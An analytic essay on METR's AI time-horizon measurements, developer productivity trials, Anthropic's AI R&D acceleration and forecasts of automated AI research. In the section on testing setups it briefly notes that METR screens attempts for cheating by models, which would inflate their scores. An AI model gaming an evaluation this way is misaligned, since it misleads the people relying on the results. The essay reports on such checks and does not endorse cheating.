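Small differences in raw scores become large differences in horizon. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the tasks, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%. Yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. This happens because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If they were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would contain about 7.5% of the tasks, and a model that solved that many more would double its horizon. A METR employee replied that the choice of curve does not explain the exponential trend, because other curves also produce one.

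The trend depends on treating each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this assumption with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, horizons went from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, mostly within the range where difficulty hardly rises. Growth since then has been in the range where difficulty rises faster, so Fithian's correction makes recent progress look more impressive.

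### Familiar questions and targeted training

Most of METR's tasks longer than a minute come from a collection called HCAST. About 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have read during training. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin tried to work out how many of these tasks are in the time-horizon benchmark, and could identify 35 of the benchmark's 46 families of related tasks. Eleven of those 35 families had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions.

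These numbers show that models could have seen the answers, but they don't establish that the models memorised them, and Witkin does not measure how much the exposure helped. One could test this by comparing success on public and unpublished tasks of the same length. If contamination helped every model equally, it would raise all the horizons without changing the growth rate. But newer models may have been trained on more of the solutions or may have memorised them better, in which case some of the growth would be spurious.

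Developers can also raise a score without using any test questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. METR has published the topics, and most of the tasks of about that length are cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises. A company could easily buy or generate similar practice problems, and OpenAI has openly trained its coding models for both fields.

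Companies have reasons besides METR's score to want models that are good at machine learning, and the post does not accuse them of chasing the score. Training for machine learning may well produce such models, but time horizons will then rise fastest in the fields where developers work hardest and will be a poor guide to other fields. METR has also conceded that developers can turn any task a computer can grade into training material, so a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid any overestimate of real performance.

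### Tidy tasks and unreliable success

METR made that concession in a list of limitations that one of the original paper's main authors wrote in January 2026. The author still believed the core results but thought many people overstated the results' precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) quotes another METR staff member, Sydney Von Arx, who also thinks people read too much into the graph.

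According to METR, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models misread what is on the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Even within programming, the time a task takes people does not always predict whether a model can do it. Better-paid freelance jobs should take people longer, but on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of such jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. METR's author did not know why there was no correlation.

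METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. None involves working with anyone else, a single mistake rarely ruins one, and the environment usually changes only when the model changes it. METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and no model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The models tested were from early 2025, and the best had a horizon of 59 minutes on the full set, so the result is weak evidence of how today's models would do. But it is a reason not to read any horizon as the length of job that a model can take over.

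The way people build benchmarks also introduces bias. METR mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. Such tasks are useful for tracking progress, but they rarely include work that will stay out of reach for a decade.

Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Extending GPT-5's curve to that success rate gives a task length of about 70 seconds. This figure is only illustrative, because METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. Still, the horizon for near-certain success is clearly much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR expects horizons at different success rates to grow at similar speeds, so models should become highly reliable at tasks of a given length some time after they first succeed at half of them. GPT-5's 80%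 horizon was about two and a half doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, a delay of about ten months if horizons double every four months.

### How long does the work take a person?

Every horizon depends on how long people took on the tasks, and Witkin thinks these times are the weakest part of the benchmark. For its 97 HCAST tasks, METR had 286 successful attempts, about three per task, from people it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for finishing and for being the fastest. Since only one person could win the speed bonus on each task, Witkin argues that most of them earned more by going slowly.

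The testers' unfamiliarity with the work also slowed them down a lot. On some tasks from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times as fast as the hired testers. In sampled recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, testers often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

METR did not comment for Witkin's article, but it answers part of the criticism in its published work. In the original paper, METR argues that the trend would still matter if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. This holds if the error is the same for every task. If all the human times were ten times too long, models would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later than the chart shows, or 13 months later at a doubling every four months. METR adds in its January list that random errors in the times have little effect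 on the growth rate, because the tasks cover such a wide range of lengths.

Witkin replies that the error probably varies with task length, since expertise may save little time on a very short task and a great deal on a long one. Suppose experts would do METR's one-hour tasks 5 times as fast as the testers and its eight-hour tasks 18 times as fast. If a model's horizon grew from one hour to eight, METR would report three doublings. Measured in experts' time, the horizon would have grown from 12 minutes to about 27, which is little more than one doubling.

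*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in November, including uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis also could not rule out that stronger testers had taken the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time too. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a similar doubt about the longer tasks, most of which have only estimated times. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The long-run trend is therefore better established than the recent acceleration or the horizon of any one model.

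### When models outgrow the test

Once a model can do nearly everything on a benchmark, its score no longer separates it from better models. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, as Lee explains, so even a model that knew every answer would score only about 93%. Anyone who looked only at MMLU would think AI had almost stopped improving.

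When a model fails too few tasks, its estimated time horizon becomes uncertain instead of getting stuck at a maximum. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, leaving too few failures to limit its 12-hour estimate from above. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, whereas for earlier models it usually ran from about half the estimate to about double. If time horizons double every four months, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 15 months of progress.

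Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or fewer might have changed a measurement of 14.5 hours to eight or 20. METR initially announced more than 14 hours for Opus 4.6, then revised the figure to about 12 after correcting its calculations in March. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR's November update, in which Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks, removed some of that doubt. But timing one programmer on a 160-hour task costs METR at least $8,000, at $50 an hour or more, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt it.

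Testers can also underrate a model whose score is far below the maximum. A model needs software that gives it tools and manages its attempts, and poorly chosen software causes avoidable failures. METR therefore tries different setups on practice tasks before the real test, and checks afterwards that the model was allowed to generate enough text. It also looks for cheating by the model, which would make its score too high, and has several people review suspicious attempts.

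Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been better than its 59-minute horizon suggested. It succeeded at about 60% of tasks that took one to two hours but failed all those that took two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. There were only six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training models in that field because the skill is dangerous. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which leads it to underestimate horizons. A task that defeats several people is probably harder than the successful people's times imply, and ErnestScribbler calculates that counting the failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

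### Developers with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure whether AI helps people with their own work. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

METR's figures suggest that this may be consistent with the time horizons measured then, though it seems to contradict them. The best model in METR's March 2025 paper had a horizon of 59 minutes, based on how long tasks took testers who did not know the code. METR's maintainers had been 5 to 18 times as fast as such testers on their own projects. If the same was true of the developers in the trial, that horizon corresponds to 3 to 12 minutes of their time, whereas the trial's tasks were meant to take an hour or two.

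Using an unreliable model also takes time. Suppose a task takes a developer time T, and that prompting the model and checking its work takes time c. If the model succeeds with probability p, and the developer does the whole task by hand whenever it fails, the average time with AI is

c + (1 − p) × T

If a developer has to do a task by hand whenever the model fails, AI saves time on average only if the model's success rate is greater than the time spent prompting and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand. On a two-hour task with half an hour of prompting and checking, a model that succeeds 20% of the time makes the developer 5% slower. At 50% it saves a quarter of the time, and at 90% it saves 65%. Even a perfect model could save no more than 75%, because the developer still spends the half hour prompting and checking. The length of tasks that models can complete can therefore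 grow many times over while productivity rises only modestly.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February, and this table compares them with those of the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
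| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. They probably understate the benefit, though, because the developers and tasks AI helped most tended to be missing from the trial. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

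The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant wrote about holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The participant also warned against citing the result even three months later. If horizons double every four months, the models tested in a year-old trial had about an eighth of the current horizon.

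A reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, put the overall speed-up at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Many developers believe they gain far more, but METR's first trial showed that such beliefs can be quite unreliable. METR now thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but regards its own data as very weak evidence of how much faster.

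A gain in speed can also differ from a gain in value. Some developers told METR that they had begun to choose tasks that suited AI, and that the quality of the finished work differed too. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore asked people separately about the speed and value of their work, but warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

### Slow adoption

Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026 have so far been about right, but the people who use AI could still be gaining quite a lot from it. If AI cut the time needed for a tenth of all work by 18%, the better of METR's later results, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 1.8%. If the tools took four years to spread, the rise would be less than half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in productivity. Even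 if AI did that tenth of the work instantly, output per hour would rise by only about 11%.

Capable models can exist for years before they have much economic effect. Before relying on a model, a firm may have to give it access to private files, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganise jobs around it. Software has adopted AI faster than most fields, yet only about 4% of changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, came from Anthropic's coding agent, according to METR's February report. Economic statistics also arrive late, so they describe a period when most people were using older models.

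However, slow adoption can be used to explain away almost any absence of results, so the best evidence comes from places where people are eager to use AI, such as OpenAI. Udinmwen reports that some of its researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents. Even so, OpenAI's figures imply much shorter horizons than METR's. Naam estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, and the ratio falls to 33 when Naam matches the models.

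Reliability seems to account for much of the rest. OpenAI's agents completed just under half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on that work must be very roughly two or three hours. Their 80% horizon of 12 minutes means they also fail at many short tasks. Some of those failures may not be due to the models' limitations, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks were impossible.

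Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar shortfall. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two that lead its combined index of benchmarks. Slow adoption can't explain that result, because Epoch AI gave the models the work directly.

On the other side, METR found in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. But Naam complains that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't judge how much weight the finding deserves.

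### When is it fair to change the test?

Even a score free of all these errors could mislead people who chose the task as a sign of general intelligence. Steve Newman's essay *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) argues that such tasks keep turning out not to require general intelligence. In the early days of computing, people assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play chess, since the only chess players they knew were people, but programs managed it by searching through moves. Newman says that five years before GPT-4, almost anyone would have thought that doing very well in an advanced school biology exam took substantial reasoning. GPT-4 did it, apparently with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge.

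Newman thinks people move the goalposts because some problems become visible only as one solves them. Engineers had to get self-driving cars to stay in their lane before they could learn about windblown rubbish, and only after dealing with that did they encounter fire crews, or pedestrians who put traffic cones on the bonnet to confuse the car. By 2023 such cars had driven millions of miles without a driver and were still not ready for general use. If AGI is similar, progress towards it also reveals how much more there is to do. Newman expected AGI to take decades, but warned that AI might master particular tasks unexpectedly soon.

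The argument is persuasive when the critic can explain how the system succeeded and point to something important that the same method can't do. It clearly meets both conditions for chess, but less clearly for the biology exam. If GPT-4 relied on stored knowledge, it should have done much worse on problems unlike any it had read, and researchers could check that. If the critic's only reason for saying that a task didn't need intelligence is that a machine has now done it, the claim can't be tested.

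Someone who used to cite AI's failure at a task as evidence that AGI was far away can't consistently treat success at the same task as irrelevant. If the task never required general intelligence, failing at it wasn't evidence that AI lacked general intelligence, and the critic should give up any confidence based on those failures. Aaronson's complaint about the "shell game" is fair against people who change the test without changing their estimate of when AGI will arrive.

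Newman's essay can also be judged this way, because it describes what the tasks AI had mastered by 2023 had in common. They needed no background information, and a qualified person could do them in a few minutes without revising. Newman warned against assuming that models would soon manage longer creative work that required revision. METR's typical long task is now debugging a complex system in which each repair uncovers new faults, and leading models can often do tasks that take a person a week. People who expected AGI to be distant because models could not do long tasks that require revision no longer have that reason.

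Newman's point about background information has held up better. METR still uses tasks that a newcomer could do, and the models Hong tested fell short on an organisation's own work. A sceptic who now puts more weight on familiarity with a workplace is making a fair correction, because Newman identified this limitation three years ago.

As AI models improve, it may become harder to say what they still lack. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and calls Anthropic's latest models "almost" there. He still finds important areas where they fall well behind people, but he finds these weaknesses harder to describe than the simple errors and invented facts of earlier models. A sceptic who senses such a weakness may be right, but nobody can check whether the next model has fixed it until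 someone can describe a task that would expose it.

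## How does a faster pace become an earlier date?

To turn a pace into a date, a forecaster needs to decide how capable AI has to become and whether the pace will hold. METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes half the time, makes the calculation easy to follow. If the longest horizon today is h, the horizon required is H, and the horizon doubles every d months, then

months to wait = d × log₂(H / h)

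The logarithm is the number of doublings between h and H. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about 5 hours.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 5 hours | Wait if it doubles every 7 months | Wait if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 5.1 | about 35 months | about 20 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | about 60 months | about 35 months |

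A forecaster who trusts the faster trend but thinks AI must manage a year of work would predict a wait of 35 months, the same as one who trusts the slower trend and requires only a month of work. The choice of threshold can therefore move the date as much as the pace does, and forecasters have much less data for choosing the threshold.

By November 2026 the leading models had reached horizons of about 40 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month in the summer of 2027 and a working year in the summer of 2028. If they double every seven months instead, they will reach those lengths in early 2028 and early 2030.

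Forecasters still have to explain why a given horizon would matter. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, long used time horizons to predict its "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. In August, Lifland and colleagues conceded that this method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponded to the milestone, or even whether any finite horizon did.

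### How long does a task need to be?

The threshold may be lower than it looks if Cotra is right that long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks. On Planned Obsolescence, she compares a software project of many months to a school arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred separate tasks of thirty seconds each. She finds it hard to think of a task that inherently takes a year, except perhaps a mathematician's struggle with one conjecture.

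One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. Suppose ten people could divide a 2,000-hour project perfectly and finish it in five weeks. Its difficulty would then be 200 hours, which is 3.3 doublings lower. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, AI would reach this project 13 months sooner.

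If Cotra's argument held completely, AI would only need to do 80-hour tasks consistently. Getting there from 5 hours takes four doublings, or 16 months at the faster pace. But if a project consists of 25 such tasks and AI succeeds at each one 80% of the time, the chance that all 25 succeed at the first attempt is about 0.4%. The project can still succeed if other AI systems notice the failures and repeat the work, which is much easier for software with good tests than for a business plan.

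GPT-5's 80% horizon was about two and a half doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If that gap persists, a model with an 80% horizon of 80 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 450 hours, which the leading models would reach around the end of 2027 at the latest pace. Cotra's argument therefore supports an earlier date, but the change is smaller than the 80-hour figure suggests. She notes that people on large projects also benefit from understanding the whole, though AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more thorough records than human teams do.

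### Why the pace may fall

Part of the recent speed-up may be a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. When it uses 1% of a model's training computation, a company can do ten times as much of it with only 9% more computation in total. Once it uses half, doing ten times as much requires 5.5 times the total. Developers may have had several years' worth of improvements available at once that needed little extra computation, and progress could slow when those improvements run out.

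A temporary speed-up would still bring the date forward. Doubling every four months for two years gives six doublings, which would have taken 42 months at the older pace of one every seven months. If progress then returned to the older pace, AI would remain 18 months ahead of the old schedule, but the lead would stop growing.

Growth in computing power may also slow. A training budget that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years, and no company can sustain that for long. A single model can exceed the trend because it is unusually large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, considers whether size explains that model's jump in capability. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than the company's Opus series. If size caused the jump, later models might improve more slowly as computing power returned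 to trend.

Another reason is that the remaining problems may be harder. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that faster progress uses up the easy improvements faster.

Even small changes in pace add up over many doublings. The next table again starts from 5 hours, and the first doubling takes four months. Each later doubling takes either 10% longer or 10% less time than the one before.

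| Horizon required | Each doubling 10% slower | Steady pace | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 25 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| A working year | 51 months | 35 months | 24 months |

In the last column, the horizon would pass every finite length within 40 months. No real quantity grows like that forever, but the calculation shows why people who expect acceleration care less about the threshold, because they think AI will pass a month, a year and a decade of work in quick succession. Lifland and colleagues say forecasters strongly disagree about how far the trend will curve upwards, which can produce vastly different predictions.

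### Why it may rise

The main reason to expect an upward curve is that AI increasingly does the work of improving AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described engineers delegating hours of work to AI agents. On average, they were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

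Eightfold growth in useful code would speed up research by less than a factor of eight. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would take 56% as long as before, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Experiments, meetings and decisions would then take up most of the researcher's time.

Anthropic had suggested a much larger effect on its staff that spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a literal fourfold gain would mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for technical staff who could fit four hours of work into every hour, with no burnout or loss of quality. The post concludes that this is very unlikely but would justify radically shorter timelines if true. Settling such questions required measuring how fast Anthropic's models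 were improving and finding out why.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR assessed how much AI R&D was accelerating at Anthropic, with the company's permission. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and is the most direct public evidence on the question. Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models' performance, training computation, staffing and AI use, including data on unreleased models. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

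The published estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

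METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, which one could argue for from the public models alone.

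When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. On this reading, each company had one speed-up from the same new kind of training. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

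That would fit the lower figure for the whole industry, since the earlier rate would already include OpenAI's speed-up. It would also make Anthropic's acceleration a poor reason to expect further acceleration. But METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, which is also evidence that larger models do not explain the whole acceleration.

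Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

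There were other limits. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the top of many of them.

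Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which might have given it a reason to look fast, but METR thought the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

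METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. A less obvious one still could, and Anthropic removed the analysis behind METR's finding. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the company's researchers much more than twofold. Cotra, who did not work on her METR colleagues' assessment or see the unredacted version, explains why in three steps.

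First, AI improves through both greater computing power and better algorithms. Suppose the old pace was 1 and each contributed half. If computing power keeps growing as before, it still contributes 0.5, so algorithms must contribute 1.5 for the total to reach 2, which means algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. If algorithms originally contributed two thirds, it has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share of it.

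Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, called Cobb–Douglas, in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √labour × √experiments

With the same computing power for experiments, doubling the pace of progress requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much.

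Third, progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Anthropic used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. At the new pace, the easy ideas run out faster while the human workforce grows at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more labour to keep the pace steady. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, AI must be multiplying labour by about 10.

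It is as if each researcher lived ten days for every day that passed outside, and could think, read and type ten times as fast, which is different from having a team of ten. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which she finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

The two numbers agree, but neither is firm. METR's first trial with software developers showed how badly people can misjudge such gains. Cotra's estimate depends heavily on its starting figure, because the second step squares any error. If we start from METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers and assume that progress comes equally from algorithms and computing power, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast. That requires only 3.2 times as much labour, before any allowance for new ideas getting harder to find.

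Cotra's calculation also shows how much the pace of progress still depends on computing power. If algorithms contribute 1.5 and computing power stops growing, the total falls from 2 to 1.5 times the old pace. It would probably fall further, since researchers would also have less new capacity for experiments.

Cotra's larger concern is that the acceleration will compound, as faster researchers build better AI, which makes them faster still. She says a naive extrapolation of this process gives superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if the compounding outpaces the growing difficulty she describes in her third step.

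### One group's revisions

The AI Futures Project published three updates in 2026, each of which used different evidence to get from a pace to a date.

In April, AI Futures Project moved its dates for Automated Coder much earlier. Kokotajlo's median moved to mid 2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid 2030. The main reason was METR's time horizon results. METR had revised its set of tasks, which made past growth look faster, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

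Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold. He had previously required an 80% horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he now thought one year would be enough. The longest 80% horizon that spring was about 1.5 hours. A simple calculation suggests that reaching three working years from there would take 66 months at his old doubling time and 48 at his new one, and that lowering the threshold to one year would cut this to 42. The faster pace therefore shortens the wait by 18 months and the lower threshold by about 6. Kokotajlo's actual dates were earlier because the group's model allows progress to accelerate.

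Opus 4.6 contributed to both changes, so there is some risk of double counting. Lowering the threshold was reasonable if the model was more useful than its horizon implied, but not just because its horizon was long.

In its August update, the group reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was now November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. No single observation caused the change. The group had added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident.

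The uplift method follows the same logic as the time-horizon calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, and that Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.25 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

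These inputs were uncertain. METR's trial implied an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. That rise would mean the part of the uplift above 1 was doubling about every two months. Lifland's dates were also uncertain. He gave Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of not arriving until after October 2070.

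Five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. This milestone is harder to reach than Automated Coder, because a company would have to prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

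From METR's report, which they named as their biggest single source, they inferred that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. *AI 2027* had scheduled that speed-up for five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

If a model assigned such a low probability to an observation, that is a reason to doubt the model, the observation, or both. The group responded partly by keeping the model and discarding all simulated futures that did not match the new figure. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May. This method shows what the old model implies if METR is right, but whatever made the model fail also affects the result.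 The forecasters looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

They also tried simpler extrapolations. One extended recent growth in research taste, a model's skill at choosing experiments, and gave July or September 2027. Another extended the share of tasks that AI had automated at Anthropic and gave late 2027. A third extended staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work and gave mid 2028. Much of the data comes from one company, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic's benchmarks or staff reports exaggerate its progress, several of these dates will be too early.

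Progress may also have been no faster than expected if the total speed-up was 1.3, the bottom of METR's range. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation for a speed-up of 1.3 gives about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz.

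Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He warns that small differences in how quickly an exponential process accelerates can greatly change the date. He also thinks many people are only now correcting old mistakes, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months.

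### What separates Kokotajlo from Erdil

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees the same progress, but his median date for full automation is 2040. In his debate with Kokotajlo, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, though he said 10% to 20% when explaining his view aloud. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, unless companies slowed down substantially.

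Erdil's estimates of a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2040 are more consistent than they may seem. If an explosion would bring full automation with it, it could account for 20 of the 50 percentage points. His chance of full automation by 2040 would then be about 38% if no explosion happens before 2029.

Erdil says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI companies have a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. AI systems find ways to use these more efficiently, which makes the systems better at finding further improvements. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude, and perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil does not think current evidence justifies much confidence that this will happen.

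One assumption is that better software keeps speeding up research even as new ideas get harder to find. Suppose a software improvement doubles the amount of research that AI can do on the same chips. If each further doubling takes 1.6 times as much research as the last, it will arrive in 80% of the time. With a first doubling of six months, all the later ones would fit within another two years, unless something else stopped them first. If each further doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research, it will take 25% longer than the last, and software progress will slow down.

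A second assumption is that a lack of computing power will not hold up experiments. In Cotra's formula, a hundred times as much labour makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast with no extra chips. This assumes that clever researchers can always make up for a shortage of experiments. But if half the time needed for each advance is spent waiting for a large training run that nobody can shorten, even unlimited labour can only double the pace.

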